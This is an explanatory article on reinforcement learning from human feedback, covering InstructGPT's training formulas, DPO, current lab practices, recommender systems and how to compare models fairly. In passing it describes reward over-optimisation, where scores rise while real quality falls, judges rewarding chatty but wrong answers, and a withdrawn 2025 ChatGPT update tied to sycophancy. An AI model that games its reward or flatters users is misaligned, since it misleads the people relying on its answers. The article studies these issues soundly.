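# RLHF in chatbots and recommendation systems: the evidence on factuality, coherence and safety of generated text

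## How models are trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first developed the technique around 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to train models to summarise text. Developers now often credit it with making the text in chatbots, recommendation systems and advertising systems more factual, more coherent and safer.

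InstructGPT is a well-documented example. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built this family of models from its earlier model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT's data, formulas and costs, and many later systems use variations of its training steps.

### From continuing text to answering

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, stresses that the resulting base model has learned only to continue text. Ouyang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3 and InstructGPT were asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more story assignments, as if the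 request had come from a list of exercises, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

Training after pretraining is called post-training. Its usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after testing how well they recognised harmful outputs and handled sensitive prompts. These labellers wrote example answers, and the SFT data contained about 13,000 prompts. The labellers wrote some of the prompts themselves, because early customers rarely phrased their requests as instructions. The rest came from customers using OpenAI's online Playground.

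The mix of prompts matters for any later claim about facts. In OpenAI's comparison set, 45.6% of customer prompts asked for free-form text, 12.4% were open questions and 4.2% asked for summaries. Most of the feedback therefore concerned requests with no single right answer. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

Human ratings of a model's answers can improve during SFT even as the model gets worse at imitating human demonstrations. After one pass through the examples, OpenAI's model began to get worse at predicting demonstrations it had not trained on. OpenAI still trained it for 16 passes because the ratings kept improving.

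### Comparisons and the reward model

The next step produces preference data, records of which outputs a judge preferred for the same prompt. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, while showing only two outputs would give one.

During training, OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with other aims. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Two training labellers chose the same answer 72.6% of the time, and members of a separate group who had produced no training data agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons to save money.

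The reward model turns these choices into a score. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from an SFT model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They removed its final layer and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. They also tried a reward model with 175 billion parameters, but its training could be unstable.

The link between scores and choices is a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It makes the chance that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given the prompt $x$, depend only on the gap between their scores:

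$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 between two answers' scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding 10 to both scores does not change the probability, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself, and scores from two different reward models are not comparable.

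Training consists of adjusting the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the labellers' choices. The quantity to minimise is

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the one the labeller rejected, $D$ is the dataset of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $r_\theta$ for the score they produce. $K$ is the number of outputs in a ranking, $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs it contains, and the logarithm is the natural one. If the reward model puts the preferred answer 1 point ahead, that pair adds 0.31 to the average. If it puts the rejected answer 1 point ahead, the pair adds 1.31. Confident mistakes cost most.

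Ouyang and colleagues found that they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together. When they mixed pairs from different prompts at random, the same answer came up repeatedly in different pairs, and the reward model overfitted (memorised the examples) within a single pass through the data.

To test how well the reward models predict the preferences of new labellers, the researchers split their labellers into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices they had trained on. The 69.6% figure is close to the rate at which two labellers agree, but the models still mispredicted about three choices in ten.

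A reward model also passes on the labellers' habits to the chatbot. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions led to this answer. They had asked labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, so the labellers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned this preference.

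### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the last step, the language model answers customer prompts from a set of about 31,000, which have no human labels, and the reward model scores each answer. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares that score with the score that a separate network predicted. PPO then makes the answer's tokens somewhat more probable if the score was higher than predicted, and less probable if it was lower. It also limits how much any one update can change the model. Each episode ends once the answer is scored, so the reward does not reflect anything a user might say or do afterwards.

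Left alone, this process would push the model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The training objective for InstructGPT therefore contains a KL penalty, a term that holds the model close to its starting point:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answers}}\left[ r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{p_\phi(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[\ln p_\phi(t)\big]$$

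Training makes this quantity as large as possible. The first average is over prompts $x$ and the answers $y$ that the model itself writes. The term $p_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $p_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the unchanged SFT model gives to the same answer. The natural logarithm ($\ln$) of their ratio, averaged over the model's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the model is penalized for differing from the SFT model. Suppose an answer receives a reward of 2.0, the model in training is ten times as likely as the SFT model to write it, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the penalty is 0.23 and the net reward is 1.77.

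Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is used because a reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training examples, and because without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. If $\beta$ is too small, the result can be over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

The final term in the formula is specific to InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning had lowered the model's results on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in next-token prediction on pretraining text, where $t$ is a passage of that text and $\gamma$ is its weight. This reversed much of the decline. Increasing $\beta$ instead worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably, and results on two of the tests never fully recovered.

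Pretraining the largest GPT-3 model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day). Fine-tuning it on demonstrations took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the computation used for pretraining. Labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's outputs to GPT-3's by a wide margin, and the researchers also found fewer made-up statements and, with some prompts, less toxic text. The preferences used in training came from a small group of mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this group does not represent everyone who uses such a model.

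### Other ways to learn from better-or-worse judgements

RLHF is one member of a family of methods, preference training, whose members share the data and differ in what they do with it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the KL-penalised objective, without InstructGPT's extra term. Mathematically, the best possible model under that objective gives each answer its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log of the new probability over the old, plus a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra quantity cancels, and the loss applies to the language model directly:

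$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(s_\phi(x,y_w) - s_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\phi(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{p_\phi(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The average is over the labellers' comparisons, and $s_\phi$ replaces the reward model's score. As before, $p_\phi$ gives the probabilities under the language model in training, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ those under a fixed reference model, normally the SFT model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and replying to single messages.

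Rejection sampling is simpler still. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer uses the top-scoring answer as an example for supervised fine-tuning. Some systems skip the fine-tuning and show users the top-scoring answer, which is called best-of-n sampling. Either way, the method can only select from answers the model already writes, and it can't screen out flaws the reward model misses.

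A second language model can compare or grade answers in place of a person, often using a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer contains. Items in the rubrics of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) fall into four categories: essential, important, optional and common pitfalls. Essential items, such as critical facts or safety checks, are those whose absence invalidates the answer. A language model writes each rubric from a question and a reference answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how an AI judge assesses each criterion and the training program combines the results into one reward. According to the paper, this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

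For some tasks, a program can determine the reward by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on a piece of code. This approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, doesn't use human preferences, but it needs an outcome that a program can check. Few programs can check whether a biography is accurate or a condolence letter is tactful, so such open-ended writing still requires rewards from human comparisons or AI judges.

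### What assistants use in 2025 and 2026

The laboratories report using human preferences alongside other training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest description of ChatGPT's training. The company fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with many reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour and whether users like the answer. In April 2025 it released an update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users, then withdrew the update within days.

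OpenAI has published less about its newer models. It lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for GPT-5.6. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, but does not mention human comparisons. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds interactions from ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, synthetic data from earlier GPT models and material created by experienced professionals. The summary does not specify whether any of those people ranked answers.

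Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, reports in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also trains towards a written statement of values, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that the document plays a "crucial role" in training. For Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) refers only to "substantial post-training" and names no algorithm.

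Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data, and Google (2026) repeated this in a training-data summary from July of that year. Business customers can also do their own preference training. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, they upload prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected response, which is the same kind of record that DPO uses.

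The Chinese company DeepSeek has moved furthest from the InstructGPT recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using rule-based checkers and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with the language model itself, which graded answers against rubrics using only a small set of human annotations. The company trained more than ten specialist models and then taught one final model to match their token probabilities, so any human judgement influences the final model only indirectly.

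A buyer learns little about how a current chatbot was trained from the statement that it "uses RLHF". To judge whether human feedback made the product more accurate, the buyer needs to know which reward signals were used in training, who or what produced them, and how the same model scored without them.

### Recommender systems and the text they carry

A recommender system chooses a few videos, products, news stories or advertisements to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Large systems usually work in stages. A fast retrieval step cuts millions of items to hundreds, for instance by finding what people with similar histories chose. A ranking model then estimates how likely the user is to click on each remaining item, watch it to the end or buy it. The operator chooses the weights used to combine these estimates.

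Suppose a shop counts a click as 1 point and a purchase as 20. A lamp with a 10% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a purchase scores 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50. A novelty mug with a 30% chance of a click and a 0.5% chance of a purchase scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. The shop therefore ranks the lamp first, but if it counted only clicks, it would rank the mug first, by 0.30 to 0.10.

The ranking model learns from logs of what the system showed and what users then did, such as clicking, reacting, buying or returning. These signals are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect, but they are hard to interpret. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a page, they may be disappointed by what they click on, and the logs contain no reactions to items that nobody saw. Operators try to correct for position and sometimes show items at random to collect the missing reactions.

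A reward model and a ranking model both predict human reactions from past ones, but those reactions differ a great deal. InstructGPT's labellers were paid to compare several answers side by side under written instructions, while a ranking model may learn from shoppers who glance at a screen with something else in mind. Ouyang and colleagues also warned that a company may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which its users may not want.

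Writing about an item also differs from choosing it, because the text makes claims that can be false. If a retailer's page describes a jacket as water-resistant, a system that ranks the jacket first makes no claim about it, but one that writes the advertising headline "Waterproof jacket" makes a false claim. Platforms now generate this sort of text in several places. A search box can imply something false without stating it, for example by suggesting the query "why was she fired" about a person who resigned. Explanations such as "because you watched three Westerns" can be wrong about why the ranking model chose a film.

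Developers can use RLHF and related methods to train the model that writes the text, drawing on comparisons by paid raters, signals from users, or a reward model that predicts clicks. When a platform reports that human feedback improved its recommendations, the system may have picked better items or described the same items in words that attract more clicks. Neither result shows that the descriptions became more accurate.

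### Factuality, faithfulness, coherence and safety

Factuality is whether what a text says about the world is true. "The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon" fails, however well the sentence reads.

Faithfulness is whether a text agrees with the source or request it was given. If a news article reports 12 people injured and a summary says 20, the summary is unfaithful. If the article was wrong and the real number was 20, the summary is factual but still unfaithful. The word "hallucination" covers statements that the model made up, whether they lack support in the source or in the facts. Ouyang and colleagues used it for output content that was not in the input on tasks such as summarising, and tested truth about the world separately. Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore measure different things.

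A coherent text is easy to follow, connects its ideas logically and does not contradict itself. A travel plan is incoherent if it has someone leave Rome on the nine o'clock train and visit a museum in Rome at ten the same morning, even if the train and the museum both exist.

Safety is harder to define, because harm depends on how a text is used. Early in the InstructGPT project, labellers marked outputs as "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this label because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the outputs. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an output denigrated a protected group or contained violent content. Evaluators today likewise tend to measure safety against a stated policy. If the policy forbids help with weapons, a model violates it by giving working instructions for a pipe bomb. Refusing to explain why fireworks have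 different colours is the opposite mistake, called over-refusal.

A preference label records which answer the labeller chose, but not whether the choice was based on factuality, coherence or safety, so the reward model is trained without that information. For example, a labeller may have to choose between a clear answer with a wrong date and a clumsy answer with the right one.

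## Which qualities need comparisons rather than written examples

A developer can teach a chatbot to write dates in a fixed format by giving it a few examples to copy. Tact is harder to teach this way. A good condolence letter depends on who died and who is writing, many different letters could be equally good, and one careless phrase can spoil any of them. Few people could state the rule that makes a letter good, but most could read two and pick the kinder one. Humour, tone, helpfulness and summary quality are similar. This is the usual reason developers collect comparisons as well as demonstrations (example answers for the model to imitate).

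A retailer that wants friendlier product descriptions can pay people to write good ones or to judge the descriptions its model already writes.

### The 2020 summarisation study

Much of the evidence comes from summarising. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models on Reddit posts, using the short summaries that users had added to their own posts as demonstrations. The filtered dataset contained 123,169 posts, roughly two thirds of them about relationships. After SFT on these summaries, the researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons from hired labellers for RLHF.

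Labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones the Reddit users had written. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of the gap arose because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries.

A perfect imitator of the Reddit users would score about 50%, since labellers could not tell its summaries from the originals. Imitation is therefore limited by the quality of its examples, and ready-made examples can be poor. Stiennon and colleagues examined a standard news dataset whose reference summaries are "highlights" from news sites. Labellers gave these an average of 5.54 out of 7, and gave 6.23 to the article's first three sentences, although those were also 50% longer. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which the opening sentences won by a wide margin. The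 highlights omitted a key point in 13 of them and contained information that was not in the article in 10, so a model that imitates such summaries may learn to make things up.

The study also tested whether a program could replace the labellers. ROUGE, a common automatic metric, measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written reference. When labellers compared two summaries from supervised models, they chose the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For summaries from the feedback-trained model, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models' scores still matched labellers' choices 62% of the time. This is probably because resemblance to the reference stops indicating quality once a model writes better summaries than the reference. When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality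 peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with a reward model.

### Testing the arguments for comparisons

Many people can recognise a good joke that they could not have written, but judging is not always easy. In one summarisation study, the instructions defined a "good summary" by its essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, and labellers learned how to weigh these through practice and feedback. They agreed with one another 72% of the time on the training data. The researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time on one sample, and reached about 95% only on comparisons they had discussed.

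One hard case was a post by a woman who felt anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was 14. One summary gave the general picture but included doubts about trying on dresses that she had not expressed. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

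Judging may also be easier for a model to learn than writing. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested this on Reddit summaries in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, using two versions of DPO. The offline version used existing comparisons. In the online version, the model wrote 25 new summaries per post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The online version performed better, even though it used no additional human judgements. A reward model much smaller than the writing model also picked out good summaries nearly as well as one of equal size.

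If the online version does better because judging is easier than writing, its advantage should disappear when the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and the online version gained about one percentage point at most. They then measured quality with a form of ROUGE. A judge can apply it only by knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. The online version gained nothing on this test. These results support this explanation of the advantage on ordinary summaries, but both versions learned from comparisons, so they don't show that comparisons beat demonstrations.

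Another argument is that many different answers can be equally good. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe SFT as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward:

$$r_{\text{SFT}}(x,y) = \frac{\mathbb{1}\{y = y^{*}\}}{p_\phi(y\mid x)}$$

Here $y^{*}$ is the example answer to prompt $x$. The numerator is 1 if the model's output $y$ matches the example word for word, and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the model's probability of writing that output, which compensates for how rarely an exact match would occur. If the example is a wedding toast about the couple's first holiday, an equally charming toast about their dog gets a reward of 0, whereas a reward model can score both highly. In practice, though, models trained by imitation learn a general style and apply it to new requests, so this weakness in the objective matters less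 than one would expect from the formula.

Demonstrations also never show what to avoid. Imitation makes the example more probable and other answers less probable overall, without singling out the bad ones. A comparison can penalise a fault the model actually has, such as opening every condolence letter with a cheerful greeting. Jiang and colleagues cite work on reasoning in which training that only penalised wrong answers often matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning. However, those answers were plainly wrong, and a tactless sentence may not be. Developers can demonstrate restraint, for instance by writing polite refusals, but only for situations they have thought of.

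The last argument concerns the way imitation adds up errors. For an example answer of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$\text{loss}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

where $y_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token. Suppose the example says "The landlord refused to replace the sofa". If the model gives "refused" a probability of 0.5, this adds 0.69 to the loss, and if it gives "sofa" a probability of 0.5, this adds another 0.69. Yet writing "agreed" for "refused" reverses the meaning, while writing "couch" for "sofa" changes almost nothing. A score for the whole text can reflect that difference. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model preferred the original 97.2% of the time.

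Imitation also trains the model only to continue text that a person wrote. In use, the model continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead to passages unlike any of its training examples, and errors can build up. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs, so it covers these situations.

Imitation loss is a poor guide to quality. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found, as with InstructGPT, that their model's answers kept improving while its predictions of unseen examples got worse. But the model was still improving through imitation. The researchers only needed another way to decide when to stop training, so they checked its answers to 50 prompts.

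### The case for a few good examples

The 2020 study has a serious weakness, because OpenAI spent thousands of labeller hours on comparisons but trained its supervised models on whatever Reddit users had posted. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair comparison would have needed a similar amount of labeller time for writing high-quality demonstrations, which they considered too expensive. Better examples might have closed some or all of the gap between the 61% and 43% figures.

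*LIMA* is the best-known evidence that written examples might be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. They selected 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or lightly edited the rest in a uniform, helpful style. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with other assistants' answers. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and 43% against GPT-4.

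Adding just 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In tests with a smaller model, using up to 16 times as much data from Stack Exchange brought no improvement, but filtering the data for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

Zhou and colleagues explain these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly everything it knows and can do in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style or format to use with people. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) goes further, reporting strong performance from examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. The hypothesis particularly challenges the case for comparisons, because it implies that a few examples should teach tone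 and manner.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave the hypothesis a precise form. They define the complexity of a task $T$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a target score $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

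Here $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model, and its length includes any prompt, training data or parameter changes it contains. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model. In tests on mathematics, translation and following instructions, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks.

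Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that getting the best performance from a pretrained model could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes, while post-trained models needed far smaller ones. They measured the size of the finished program but not the work needed to find it. Making a chatbot tactful might therefore require only a small change to the model, but developers might still need thousands of comparisons to find it.

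### Replies to *LIMA*

The headline percentages for LIMA count ties as successes. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critical forum post, reports wins without ties. Crowd workers preferred LIMA to DaVinci003 44% of the time and DaVinci003 to LIMA 35% of the time. Against GPT-4, LIMA won 18% and lost 57%. The assistants also came from different pretrained models, so neither result isolates the effect of RLHF. Zhou and colleagues warn that writing training examples like LIMA's takes a lot of mental effort, and that bad luck in generating the output or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak answer. For a company with millions of users, rare failures may matter more than the typical reply.

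Another reply is that preference judgments can reward a chatty style over a correct answer. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers in pairs, using LIMA's judging instructions, it chose the LIMA copy's chatty answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's answer 0.24% of the time.

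In the same study, formatting errors largely disappeared after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly treats much of what alignment changes as stylistic, but reasoning as perhaps less so. These findings suggest that a few examples are not enough for every quality. They don't show that comparisons are needed, because Raghavendra and colleagues improved reasoning with more written examples. In their test, "style" meant laying out an answer in the required steps, which is much simpler than being tactful.

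Nathan Lambert also objects to the word "superficial", but for a different reason. In *How RLHF works, part 2* (2024), he argues that style is valuable in itself and closely tied to the information it conveys, so a model that is more fun to use is a better product. He also warns about preference data in which GPT-4 chooses the better answer. GPT-4 favours long answers and answers like its own, so training on its choices can make a model wordier and raise its scores on automatic leaderboards without making it more useful.

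### Demonstrations and comparisons on the same budget

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, came closest to the comparison missing from the 2020 study. They trained models on 100 to 20,000 examples, varying the share that were demonstrations and mainly using DPO to learn from the rest. They did more than 1,000 training runs, covering summaries, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics.

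With fewer than about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, some demonstrations followed by a larger share of comparisons usually worked best. For summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

Comparisons alone worked badly. Without demonstrations, the models often answered mathematics problems in a word or phrase instead of working through the steps, and DPO did little to change this. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before training on comparisons raised results on analytical tests by 15 to 20%.

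Prices do not settle whether to collect written examples or comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison, but these come from different projects. Writing a tactful letter or a good joke would surely cost more than these estimates, while judging one might not cost much more.

The experiment favours comparisons for summaries and helpfulness once a model has learned the basics, but all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpfulness of answers, although a chatty style had easily swayed it in mathematics. The example summaries again came from Reddit users. None of these studies tested thousands of excellent summaries by paid, skilled writers against comparisons costing the same amount, so how much poor examples contributed to the 2020 result remains unknown.

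### Choosing a method for each quality

If a program can check the quality, the developer should start with that check. Otherwise, a few hundred careful demonstrations are a sensible first step, since they are useful even if comparisons follow. Comparisons are worth adding when the model's answers are acceptable but uneven and people can reliably pick the better ones. To test whether they can, two people can judge the same 50 pairs separately. If they agree only about half the time, the instructions need work before anyone collects thousands of labels. Using several judges per pair also helps. In the 2020 study, taking the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

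The rows on tone, tact and humour below extend the evidence from summaries and helpfulness, because none of these experiments tested those qualities separately.

| Quality | Best method | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Length limits, required fields, banned words | Automatic check | A program can apply the rule exactly. |
| Correct mathematics or working code | Automatic check, after some demonstrations | Judges may prefer a well-presented wrong answer. Demonstrations teach the model to show its steps. |
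| Product details such as size or material | Automatic check against the product record | A judge without the record cannot spot a plausible error. |
| Answering a request in a standard layout | Demonstrations | About 100 examples can be enough, and one good layout serves many requests. |
| A brand's tone | Demonstrations, then comparisons | Examples establish the voice. Comparisons can catch lapses that the writers did not foresee. |
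| Helpfulness on open-ended requests | Comparisons, after some demonstrations | Many answers are acceptable, and comparisons paid off on larger budgets. |
| A good summary | Comparisons, after some demonstrations | Judges weigh coverage against brevity, and ROUGE fails on better summaries. |
| Tact | Comparisons, by people like those who will read the text | One phrase can spoil a reply, and the right wording depends on the situation. |
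| Humour | Comparisons, by several members of the intended audience | Good jokes are hard to write on demand, and tastes differ too much to rely on one judge. |

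## Comparing two models fairly

To find out whether training on comparisons has improved a chatbot's answers, developers usually measure its win rate, which is how often judges prefer its output to another model's. The win rate also depends on the other model, the prompts and the judges, so the same chatbot can have very different win rates.

### Four ways to score answers

In a side-by-side comparison, a judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Judges can notice small differences this way because they don't have to keep a fixed standard in mind. In the 2020 summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. The labellers then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better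 than the other.

Readers need the number of wins, losses and ties, because the way ties are counted can change the reported result. If a new model wins 120 of 400 comparisons, loses 80 and ties 200, its developer can truthfully report that it won 60% of the decided comparisons, that it won 55% with each tie counted as half a win, or that it matched or beat the old model 80% of the time.

A model can also have a high win rate because its rival was poor. Ratings from 1 to 7 give a better measure of absolute quality. In the summarisation study, labellers gave the top rating to 45% of the summaries from the larger feedback-trained model, 20% of those from a supervised model of the same size and 23% of those written by the Reddit users. But raters use such scales differently, and one person's 5 may be another's 6, so the same people should rate both models.

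Yes-or-no error labels each cover one fault. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers answer 11 yes-or-no questions about each output, including whether it followed the instruction, made something up or contained violent content. These labels can show what kind of improvement took place, but rare faults require a lot of data. Seven of the 11 faults were too rare for the researchers to find significant differences between models.

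An AI judge can do any of these three jobs. It costs far less than a person and can score thousands of answers in an afternoon, but it has its own biases.

### The choice of rival

The InstructGPT results show how much a win rate depends on the baseline. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 percentage points. But plain GPT-3 often failed to treat requests as instructions. Two of the researchers competed to fix this, each spending an hour looking for introductory text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. Against GPT-3 with the winning text, InstructGPT's win rate was 71%, plus or minus 4 points. An improved prompt had therefore removed 14 of the 35 points by which InstructGPT's win rate exceeded 50%.

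Neither figure isolates the effect of human comparisons, because InstructGPT had also learned from written demonstrations. The supervised model is a more relevant baseline, and Ouyang and colleagues report a win rate of 73.4% (±2 points) against it.

The win rate against the supervised model is slightly higher than the 71% against prompted GPT-3, even though labellers generally rated the supervised model above prompted GPT-3. The margins of error overlap, so we can't tell from these win rates which of the two models was stronger.

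It is also risky to infer how two models compare from their win rates against a third, so a direct comparison is better. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of GPT-3 on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks, and it won 29.8% of its comparisons with the supervised baseline. InstructGPT won 73.4% against the same baseline. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those two figures imply that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model about 87% of the time. In a direct comparison, it won 78%, give or take 4 points.

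The prompts can also favour one model. Most of the test prompts came from customers who were already using early InstructGPT models and had phrased their requests to suit them. The researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results changed little. They also kept the test customers' prompts out of the training data. Labellers who had not produced any training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

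### What an ablation must hold fixed

Suppose a company announces that judges prefer version 4 of its chatbot to version 3 in 60% of comparisons, and credits training on human feedback. Version 4 may also have a larger pretrained model, newer training data, web search and different hidden instructions. Any of these changes could have produced the result, though it can still help a customer decide whether to upgrade.

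An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system and keeps the rest the same. To measure the effect of preference training, the developer makes two copies of a supervised model and gives only one of them preference training. Both copies answer the same new prompts, with the same hidden instructions, tools, length limit and settings for randomness. The judges see the answers in random order, without the models' names.

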